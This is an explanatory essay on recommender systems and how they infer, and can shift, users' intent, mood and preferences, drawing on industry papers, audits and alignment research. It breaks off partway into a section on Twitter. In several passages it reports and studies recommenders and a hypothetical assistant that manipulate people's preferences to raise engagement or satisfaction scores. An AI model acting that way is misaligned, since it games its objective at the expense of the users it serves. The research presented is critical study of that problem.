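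ByteDance's engineers used seven days of advertising data to simulate how often a model should be updated. They measured the probability that the model would rank a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A model that stopped learning after five days scored about 79.4 per cent on the last two days. Updating it every five hours raised the score to 79.66 per cent, and updating it every half hour raised it to 79.80 per cent. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved the measure by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. The benefit of fresh data therefore differed greatly between the two tests, and both used advertisements, not entertainment feeds.

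Newer systems rebuild their profile of the user for every request. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and shopping platform, where it chooses advertisements for live broadcasts in which people sell goods. A user may go from watching idly to comparing products to buying one in a short time, so the system updates its estimate of the user's intent whenever it records a new action.

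The estimate uses the broadcasts the person recently entered, taken one at a time, in pairs and in groups of ten. The last 20 entries therefore produce 20 detailed tokens (lists of numbers), 10 intermediate ones and 2 coarse ones. The detailed tokens can reflect a sudden change of interest, while the coarse ones summarise a longer pattern. Likes, clicks on the shopping cart and orders go into separate sequences because an order is much stronger evidence that someone wants a product than a glance at a broadcast.

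In a live test, the share of people who entered an advertised broadcast rose by 8.5 per cent, clicks on the shopping cart rose by 7.4 per cent, and advertising revenue rose by 16.1 per cent. Ye and colleagues had also changed how the system represents broadcasts and how it learns from feedback, so these gains belong to the whole system. During training, each example also gets a weight:

weight = evidence of intent × value of the user to advertisers × commercial value of the advertisement

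The system therefore learns most from purchases by users who are valuable to advertisers. Its estimate of intent serves Kuaishou's revenue as well as the user's purpose.

*Atomic Intent Reasoning* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which uses a large language model to interpret behaviour. Running the model for every request would be too slow and expensive, so it interprets single actions in advance. For each action, the model receives the type of action, a description of the video or product, and the user's gender, age and location. It returns one or more labels that run from general to specific, such as "outdoor → camping → tents". When a user opens the shop, the system looks up the labels for that person's recent actions and combines them. This handles about 400 times as many requests as calling the language model each time.

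The strength of an interest depends on how many actions support it and how recent they are:

strength = log(1 + N) × Σ exp(−λ × time since each action)

N is a weighted count of clicks, orders and views, and λ determines how fast old actions lose importance. Suppose Ruth clicked on three tents an hour ago and on ten history books two days ago, and each click counts as 1. With λ = 0.1 per hour, the tents have a strength of about 3.8 and the books about 0.2. With λ = 0.01, the tents have a strength of about 4.1 and the books about 14.8. The system's estimate of what she is interested in "now" therefore depends on both her clicks and the λ an engineer chose.

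The shop then favours products that match her strongest current interests. In Kuaishou's live test, the value of goods sold rose by 3.4 per cent. However, the language model infers why people clicked without any explanation from them. Because it receives the user's gender and age, it may give different labels to the same click by a young man and an older woman.

### How fast interests change on TikTok

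TikTok users often assume that liking a video immediately brings more of the same. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, tested this with records that 100 users downloaded from their accounts and donated. They analysed 2.65 million of the videos with a model that processes picture and sound, and sorted them into 100 clusters of similar content, such as cooking or pets. Separately, 22 people compared pairs of videos and correctly identified the pair from the same cluster 85 per cent of the time.

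On an average day, a user's feed contained videos from about 52 clusters, but half of the viewing time went to five of them. About four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a typical user's top five clusters accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time. People's interests therefore seem narrow on a given day and broad over the longer term, which would favour models that respond to a user's current interests. Some of the daily change may be chance, since the feed averaged 332 videos a day, or only about six per cluster. Viewing time also depends on what TikTok offered, so it is unclear from these figures whether the person or the feed changed.

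Masood and colleagues measured how similar each liked or shared video was to the videos shown before and after it. On their scale, two videos about gaming were 28 units apart, and each was about 58 units from a video of a concert. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it. For shares, the difference was 5.3 units. If a like immediately changed the feed, the videos after it should have been closer to the liked one.

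They suggest that a run of similar videos may prompt people to press the like button, or that TikTok may show more varied videos after someone has reacted. The comparison does not prove that likes have no effect, because there was no group who saw the same videos without pressing the button to show what would have come next anyway. The test also did not look at viewing time or at effects that build up over several days.

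The study also included an experiment with 34 people recruited online, who each used TikTok for two ten-minute sessions. In one, a browser extension secretly removed 30 per cent of the videos. Participants rated that session 4.79 out of 7 for engagement on average, compared with 5.26 for the ordinary feed. In a group of 21 for whom the extension removed only 5 per cent, the ratings hardly differed. Masood and colleagues think the missing videos disrupted a planned sequence. If so, TikTok chooses each video partly for its place among the others, just as sequence models take account of the order of a user's history.

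### Asking about mood and estimating it

A person's mood is harder to establish than a plan to buy a tent. In *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems*, Hasan and Bunescu (2025) follow the psychologist Klaus Scherer in separating emotions, moods and attitudes, which people mix up in everyday language. An emotion, such as anger, is a short, intense response to something in particular. A mood, such as gloominess, is more diffuse and lasts longer. An attitude, such as liking jazz, is fairly stable. All recommender systems deal with attitudes in some way, and affective ones also try to take emotions or moods into account.

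The simplest way to learn a user's mood is to ask. In 2021, the French music-streaming service Deezer introduced Flow Moods, which lets a listener pick a mood such as "chill", "party" or "melancholy" and plays songs that fit both that mood and the listener's usual taste. The choice is explicit feedback, and the listener can change it with one tap. Someone who is sad may pick melancholy songs for company or party songs for distraction, and Deezer doesn't need to know how they feel to play what they picked.

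Other systems estimate mood from behaviour, past use and context. Systems could also use body signals, such as tone of voice, which the Amazon Halo analysed. These signals may work less well for moods than for emotions. Hasan and Bunescu cite the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that emotions have characteristic facial expressions and bodily patterns that moods may lack.

Platforms can collect behavioural data more easily, but it is ambiguous. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a feed that labels people "stressed" if they scroll a lot and watch little, and "disappointed" if they use the app passively. The feed normally recommends whatever should engage them most, but if a negative state persists for about three days, it switches to a method that also rewards emotional recovery. In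 the paper's tests, this method improved recovery and kept most of the engagement.

However, those tests used 1,000 simulated users, and the researchers' own rules assigned their emotions. The tests therefore show that the software can improve a score its designers defined, not that it can recognise stress. If Ruth scrolled past forty clips while looking for a documentary, the system would label her stressed.

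Evidence that large platforms deliberately estimate users' emotions is limited. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook had prepared for an advertiser. It described how the company could identify when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook replied that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that the company offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is evidence that Facebook had studied teenagers' feelings and discussed them with an advertiser, but not that it used them to rank anyone's feed.

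Patents are even weaker evidence, because companies patent many methods they never use. In 2021 Spotify obtained a patent on choosing music based on a speaker's emotional state, age, gender and accent, estimated from their voice. The company said that year that it had never used the method in its products and had no plans to.

Users' impressions are the most common evidence. In July 2026 the *New York Times* published interviews with people whose feeds had filled with videos about heartbreak after a relationship ended. In *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*, Wolfe describes Jasmine Barnett, an accountant in Atlanta, whose feed changed within days from comedy sketches and fitness clips to heartbreak videos. TikTok records how long people watch, how fast they scroll and what they like, share or comment on, but, as Wolfe notes, it cannot read emotions.

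Those records may be enough to infer a user's mood. Someone whose partner has just left will probably linger on videos about breakups, and people who lingered on such videos before went on to watch more of them. A model trained on these patterns can follow a person's mood without any variable labelled "mood" and without anyone at the company intending it. Barnett's story fits this explanation but is not a test of it, since she may also have noticed such videos more because of the breakup, or searched for some herself.

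### An audit of YouTube

*YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) used 560 automated accounts to test for such an effect in the "Up Next" list beside a video. According to a 2016 paper by YouTube's engineers, the recommendation model combined an embedding of the user, based mainly on past behaviour, with context such as the current video, the time of day and the device. For someone who is not signed in, only the context is available.

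Each account started from a video about news, fitness or gaming, or from a randomly chosen video. It then received 20 recommendations, and a program scored their transcripts for the account's assigned preference. The program scored anger, grievance and group identity by counting related words, such as "we" and "they" for group identity, and scored positive and negative tone with an automatic measure of sentiment. The account added the highest-scoring video to its history and repeated the process for 100 videos. Some accounts had a meaningless preference for transcripts that used the letter "h" often, and others picked videos at random.

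The table gives the percentage by which recommendations scored higher than those shown to the random accounts. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Assigned preference | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 138 | 271 | 116 | 90 |
| Grievance | 60 n.s. | 163 | 148 | 61 n.s. |
| Group identity | 84 | 74 | 65 | 55 |
| Negative tone | 77 | 46 | 55 | 24 n.s. |
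| Positive tone | 49 | 41 | 4 n.s. | 46 |
| Letter "h" | 32 n.s. | 27 n.s. | 25 n.s. | 20 |

Accounts that chose angry videos were offered many more of them. The contrast with the letter "h" is partly due to the use of percentages, since a word count that starts low can easily double. The standardised effect, which divides the difference by how much the scores vary, was 0.48 for both anger and the letter "h" among accounts with a random starting video. In that group, positive tone had a larger effect (0.53) than negative tone (0.30), but negative tone had the larger effect for news, fitness and gaming. The title's emphasis on negative emotions therefore fits some of the results better than others.

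Habib and Nithyanand expected YouTube to match an account's emotional preference more closely when it could use the account's history. They tested this by also requesting recommendations for the same videos while signed out. The signed-out recommendations instead matched the preference more closely in 17 of 20 comparisons. For anger, the signed-in recommendations scored 6 to 9 per cent lower. Most of the effect in the table must therefore come from the video on the screen, because an angry video tends to lead to other angry videos for everyone. Personalisation may even have weakened the effect, perhaps because YouTube adds variety for people whose history it has.

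Another test isolated the effect of an account's past choices. At intervals, all accounts requested recommendations for the same fixed set of videos, which were unrelated to their preferences. On news videos, accounts that had been choosing angry videos got recommendations that scored 14 per cent higher for anger than those of the random accounts. The differences for gaming and random videos were smaller and not significant. For group identity, the differences were 10 to 15 per cent and significant in all three categories. For the letter "h", they were about 2 per cent. Past choices therefore affected recommendations for unrelated videos, but the effect was much smaller than the differences in the table.

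The match also grew stronger over time. On a normalised scale, the anger accounts started 0.925 above the random ones, and the gap widened by 0.005 with every video, or about 0.5 over a hundred. YouTube's model may have been gradually learning the preference, or a program that always picks the angriest video may find angrier ones the longer it looks. Habib and Nithyanand could not separate the two explanations.

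The researchers also could not tell whether YouTube was responding to anger or to something that goes with it. If a fitness channel's host rants about rivals, a model could be responding to the topic, the presenter or the audience rather than the anger. The accounts also behaved unlike people, always choosing the most extreme video and never liking, skipping or searching for anything. Transcripts leave out music, pictures and tone of voice. The audit shows that emotional tone can persist in recommendations, mainly through the current video and to some extent through past choices, but it does not show that YouTube estimates what anyone feels.

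### Present needs and vulnerable moments

Inferring what users want or feel at the moment can serve them well. When Ruth is exhausted at midnight, a 50-minute film about medieval trade may be the wrong suggestion, even if she would choose it on most other evenings. A shopper comparing tents needs to see other tents, not the novels she usually buys. A feed can also help with a painful situation. Ana Ruiz, whom Wolfe also interviewed, said that videos about breakups made her feel "seen" and helped her understand what had been wrong with her relationship.

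Behaviour that reveals a user's need can also reveal a weakness that a recommender may exploit. Jason Salem, who is in his late twenties, spent hours a day on videos that promised to repair his relationship. "I wanted the hope," he said, though he later thought they had prolonged his grief. Jodi Halpern, a professor of bioethics at Berkeley, told Wolfe that prolonged dwelling on a lost partner can make it harder to recover. A model optimised for viewing time will count Salem's hours as a success and recommend more such videos. A model optimised for sales may learn when people are most willing to pay for false hope.

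An estimate of what a user wants can also become outdated. Barnett was glad of the breakup videos at first, but after several weeks she wanted them to stop, and they kept appearing even though she tried to block them. Her behaviour may not have made this change clear to the system, since a person can watch a sad video to the end while wishing it were not there.

Platforms can use the same kind of inference to protect people. TikTok said in 2021 that it had designed its feed to interrupt repetitive patterns and was testing ways to avoid clusters of videos that would be harmless one at a time. The software has to detect such a cluster before it can break it up. The feed that Jain and colleagues propose goes further and tries to improve the user's mood, so a company would have to decide how someone ought to feel. Wolfe reports that some experts and users find the existing safeguards inadequate.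 The law limits some forms of emotion recognition, as the section "What the law requires" explains.

### Comparison with collaborative filtering

The two approaches overlap, because models of momentary states also learn from everyone's behaviour. If Ruth watches two clips at midnight, the app may offer a third because many people with similar viewing sequences went on to watch another. Monolith's minute-by-minute updates adjust embeddings of users and items much like those in matrix factorisation, and a platform can combine both approaches in one ranking score. The table therefore compares typical forms of each.

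| | Collaborative filtering | Inferring a momentary state |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Ratings or behaviour of many users, often collected over months or years | One user's recent actions in order, plus context such as time and device, interpreted by a model trained on many users |
| Time scale | Usually months or years | From the current video to about a month |
| What the system represents | A lasting position relative to other users and items | A likely next action, a current interest or, in some systems, a mood |
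| What a user could inspect | Past ratings and viewing, and sometimes the items behind a recommendation | Recent activity, and labels such as "camping" or "continue watching" if the company displays them |
| What a user could correct | A rating or an entry in the history, usually with a gradual effect | A wrong label or a chosen mood, if the app has a control for it; otherwise only later behaviour |

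## Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Whether a system compares Ruth with other users or estimates what she wants tonight, it learns mainly from what people do. Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The system will probably then recommend more videos like the second. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more. Or the video may only have caught the viewer's eye. In that case, the viewer may have no preference between the two kinds, may think the second kind is a waste of time and prefer the first, or may want something different from both. Some people also watch videos they hate, and in the case of the talking spouse, nobody was watching. All six explanations are consistent with the twelve-second record, but they call for different recommendations.

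Economists often infer preferences from choices, an approach Paul Samuelson set out in the 1940s. In two papers from the 1970s, Amartya Sen objected that this cannot work, because people have desires that an observer cannot see. In Brown's example, someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen concluded that we need other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

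Someone who only watches behaviour misses what Harry Frankfurt calls second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also wish not to want it (a second-order desire). Brown uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on desires one endorses on reflection, and considers it one part of being one's authentic self. He contrasts this with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

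Brown argues that recommender systems work against volitional alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour that is poor evidence of second-order desires. This seems too sweeping, because if someone watches only what they are glad to have watched, a system that follows their habits also serves the desires they endorse. It would help to know when people's habits differ from the desires they endorse.

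### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how a platform can misread what its users want. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. The platform in the model aims to make users happy but observes only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

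Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the latest item, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **p, or moreishness,** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- **q, or span,** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
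- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. The expected session length T and the expected benefit S are therefore:

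E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away from the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose Ruth has W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish, both when their value stays at v = 2 and when they also become more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p.

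| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Benefit if v stays at 2 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Ruth stays away | Ruth stays away |

With v fixed at 2, the platform records sessions doubling in length while Ruth's benefit falls from 5 to 0. If the videos become any more moreish, she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. When the videos also become more enjoyable, moderate moreishness helps Ruth, and her benefit peaks at p = 0.5. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, just before she quits, when her benefit has again fallen to 0.

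Longer sessions can also mean that the platform has improved. If p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 2.1, Ruth again watches ten videos on average, but her benefit is 11. So the platform cannot tell from the length of a ten-video session whether it was worth a great deal to her or nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is not the content with the greatest benefit, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer (higher q) while giving them less per item (lower v). The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour (p = 0). Suppose someone wants to mend a tap. Clear instructions with q = 0.5 and v = 4 take two videos on average and give a benefit of 6. A drawn-out series with q = 0.9 and v = 1.3 takes ten videos on average and gives a benefit of 3. A platform that maximises session length will recommend the series.

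Maximising session length works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose that p is never above 0.05 and v is always within 0.05 of 2. A feed with p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 2 gives sessions of 10 videos and a benefit of 10. Another with p = 0.05, q = 0.9 and v = 1.97 gives sessions of 10.05 videos and a benefit of 9.65. The platform picks the second, which costs the user only 3.5 per cent of the possible benefit. If a is the upper limit on p, and b is the most by which v can differ from a typical value v₀, the loss can never exceed:

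2b × E[T] + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

Here E[T] is the session length for the content that is best for the user. In the example, the limit is about 1.1, so the user gets at least 8.9 out of 10.

The model also applies to the mixture in Ruth's feed, because a random mix of two kinds of content behaves like content with the weighted average of their parameters. Suppose that documentaries have p = 0.1 and v = 3, clips have p = 0.9 and v = 1.5, and q is 0.8 for both. With documentaries alone, she watches 5.1 videos per session and gets a benefit of 9.9. When half the videos are clips, she watches 6 and the benefit falls to 5.3. Clips alone would make her leave, so a platform that tunes the mix for session length will settle on about 85 per cent clips. At that mix, she watches 8.5 videos and gains almost nothing.

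A platform cannot observe p, q or v directly, but it can look for signs of them. Kleinberg and colleagues propose inserting a prompt to take a break into the feed. Someone who is still interested will carry on, while someone kept there only by the impulsive self may leave. Longer sessions are also a warning sign if fewer people are opening the app. In the model, opening the app is a reflective decision, so the number of visits, which Instagram's engineers use as their main measure, gives a company information that time spent does not. Visits are a less reliable guide when people arrive through a friend's link, since the reflective self had no chance to refuse.

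Kleinberg and colleagues give no data on real users, and their model leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that people accurately predict how much a visit will benefit them. If Ruth always expects to stop after five videos but keeps watching, she may keep opening an app that makes her worse off.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues can separate what Ruth wants from her lapses because they build the separation into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that nobody could find it in her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases:

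planner(reward function) = behaviour

An observer sees only the right-hand side. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person's goals are. Ruth's midnight clips fit at least four accounts:

- She values clips most and chooses what she values.
- She values nothing, and her planner simply produces clips.
- She values clips least and always chooses what she values least.
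- She values documentaries on most nights but acts on impulse when she is tired.

All four predict the same viewing. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The first three accounts need little more than a description of Ruth's behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible. The fourth probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify when she is impulsive and how strongly, but they offer this only as a conjecture. They also show that reversing both the goals and the planner makes the program barely longer. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot even establish whether Ruth is pursuing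 her goals or avoiding them.

To choose between the accounts, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Revealed preference assumes that people choose what they value most. A common refinement assumes that people make random errors, so they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. Some researchers specify a systematic bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. An observer who sees the same viewing history can reach different conclusions about what Ruth wants, depending on which of these assumptions they use.

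Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds an excellent hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or his confidence could tell which goal she had. But seeing this in a human brain requires knowing what its internal signals mean.

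People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The result therefore does not rule out such inferences, but it means a company cannot avoid the assumptions by collecting more clicks. Nor can it avoid them by running surveys, because answering a question is behaviour too. If Ruth says she wants documentaries, the company still has to assume that her calm answer is better evidence of her goals than her midnight viewing.

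Companies could misuse even a correct separation of users' preferences from their irrationalities. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) simulates a video service in which five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, relate to what people enjoy, and five others, such as cliffhangers and listicles, relate to their irrationalities. It compares recommenders given information about a user's preferences, irrationalities, both or neither. A company that wants people to watch videos to the end could use both kinds of information.

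### Whether to believe what people say

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, complain that engineers use behaviour both to run recommender systems and to evaluate them. A system that learns from clicks and is judged by clicks can look successful even if users regret every click. Ekstrand and Willemsen want designers to ask users what they like, how much control they want and how they see the system. They hope recommenders can then support users' "better selves", for example by helping them become fitter or more culturally aware.

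Answers also have weaknesses. Ruth may tick "history" because she would like to be someone who spends her evenings watching it. If for six months she has abandoned every documentary after ten minutes, the tick is evidence of that wish, but perhaps not of anything she would enjoy. She may also give the answer that sounds most respectable. And "more history" is vague, since it could mean long films about medieval trade or short clips of tank battles.

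Careful judgements can be unreliable too. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a project that asks people to compare videos in pairs and collects their judgements in a database. Its designers expect that many contributors will overlook the side effects of promoting a video to a large audience. They distinguish ordinary preferences from "volitions", which are what we would prefer to prefer, and hope to learn which judgements are closest to volitions.

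*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research which found that people often form preferences while answering a question, and that logically equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers. These include "preference reversals", in which people rank option A first under one method and option B first under another. For example, Ruth might pick the clip when choosing what to play next, but give the documentary more stars when rating both. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking changes their order.

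Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it would be rational to do in a choice between gambles, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. Even considered preferences can therefore depend on which arguments a person happens to hear.

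A preference that someone forms while answering a question can still be their own. Brown suggests that the lawyer's wish to paint may have formed only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Whether she still stands by it later matters more. A single survey answer cannot show that, but the same answer to several differently worded surveys, taken weeks apart, would be better evidence.

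People also change their minds for good reasons, and then it is unclear which statement should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Her first instruction was explicit, considered and meant for this situation, but following it means overruling an adult who is saying what she wants now.

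### When behaviour is the better evidence

Behaviour can reveal things that people would never think to say. The journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual through recommendations she could not have asked for in advance. Brown worries that if a music service played only what its users requested, House would never have come across the playlist that made her wonder about her sexuality. He suggests that a system could describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of the same, which would leave the user in control but could also teach them something.

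But a wrong guess about why a recommendation appeared can do harm. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman reduces contact with her conservative relatives in response to posts that she sees only because of where she lives.

Some behaviour is also more informative than the rest. Suppose Ruth searches for a documentary by name on a Sunday afternoon, finishes it and returns for the sequel. She had a chance to reconsider at each step, whereas the app started the fortieth clip automatically. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, her reflective self was in control on Sunday. Such behaviour may be better evidence of what she wants than a box she ticked when she signed up. The section "Experiments comparing chosen, stated and algorithmic feeds" covers measurements of how often people's viewing departs from what they say they want.

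### The charge of paternalism

Critics may object that giving priority to the reflective self means deciding what is good for other people. Ruth may be content with her clips, and the idea that her "real" self prefers medieval trade may only reflect a designer's taste. Ekstrand and Willemsen come close to deciding for users when they write that a recommender for behaviour change must predict what users "should" choose. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a machine that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person, though they add that the framework does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

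One reply is that a feed cannot be neutral. A platform that ranks by watch time favours whichever self was in control during the watching, as the host does by refilling the bowl. Taking reflection seriously does not require a ban on clips. The table above shows Ruth doing better with some moreishness than with none, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that a thoughtful host would still serve crisps. Suggesting a break does not overrule Ruth, because she can carry on watching.

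The objection is much weaker if the standard comes from the user. Frankfurt's second-order desires are the person's own, and Ekstrand and Willemsen want to help people live the life "they desire to lead". The platform follows Ruth's judgement if she asks for documentaries on weeknights and can withdraw the request, but it follows its own if it infers from her clicks that she ought to want them. User control still does not settle cases like Alice's, in which a person asks in advance to be overruled.

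### Systems that change preferences

A feed may change Ruth's preferences as well as infer them. A system that maximises long-term engagement can increase it by shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content is available for them or because people who hold them are more predictable. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Similarly, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her beforehand.

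Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict such changes before they launch a new system. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what people saw and chose. The model estimates each person's preferences at every point and how they change. It needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.
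2. Simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. These define a trust region, and the method penalises a recommender for moving people outside it.

An earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), introduced the trust region as the behaviour around a "safe policy". In the 2022 version there are two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop if the recommender chose at random, which the researchers call natural shifts. The recommender then maximises:

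value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

All three terms score the same chosen items. The constants ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline, and in the experiments all three terms had equal weight. If a system makes people love what it shows them, the first term rises, but the other two fall unless people would also have valued those items under their earlier or natural preferences.

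Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A short-term recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-term one also plans for later choices. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
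| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but users' choices had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences. It had driven nearly all users towards the same preferences. The short-term recommender did this too, though less strongly, so ignoring the future did not prevent the problem. The penalty kept people much closer to both baselines, but it reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would willingly accept one that large.

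The researchers designed the simulated world so that some preferences made people more predictable and the recommender benefited from manipulating them. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work where that incentive exists, but it does not measure how common the incentive is. In 2022 the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders cause harmful shifts in practice. They use "preferences" to mean only what a person would choose at a given moment, which leaves out Ruth's wish to watch fewer clips.

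### Choosing a baseline

A system designed to avoid unsafe preference shifts needs a definition of which shifts are safe. If initial preferences are the baseline, the system treats every change as suspect, including Ruth's growing interest in history. A random feed is an odd proxy for natural development because it reflects whatever people happen to upload. Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how a person would develop if they could access and take in all content, but nobody can do this, so the data doesn't exist.

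In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should serve when people change.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that ends in approval is allowed |
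| The person at the start | The system can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help people to improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait can win, although it later costs the system people's trust |
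| One version of the person, such as one free of biases | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximises the total of his reactions at the time will convert him. Judging by initial preferences would protect Bob but harm Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

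A considered preference belongs in the seventh row of the table, because the authority is the person who has reflected. For Ruth, someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough, and whether a conclusion she reached after a year of using the feed is her own or partly a product of the feed. The strict rule in the last row avoids that decision, but it rules out any action for Bob, since his two possible selves disagree completely.

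Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can make the same numbers look harmless or even desirable. Suppose Bob finds medieval trade dull and scores the first documentary at −100, but scores every later one at 100. Many people would say the system had given him a new interest.

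## Experiments comparing chosen, stated and algorithmic feeds

Experiments with real users usually measure only one or two of four outcomes: satisfaction in the moment, regret, self-control problems and considered preferences. Results that seem to conflict may therefore come from measuring different outcomes. Suppose Ruth watches clips on her phone for an hour. She may enjoy them at the time and also regret not spending the hour differently. If she had meant to stop after ten minutes, economists would say she has a self-control problem. Even if she enjoyed the clips and regretted nothing, her considered preference might be for the app to show her something else on most evenings.

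### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Researchers often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Because users chose those accounts, the comparison shows what ranking adds to their own choices. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from the person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

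The table shows the average difference between the ranked and chronological tweets, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Participants' answers | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
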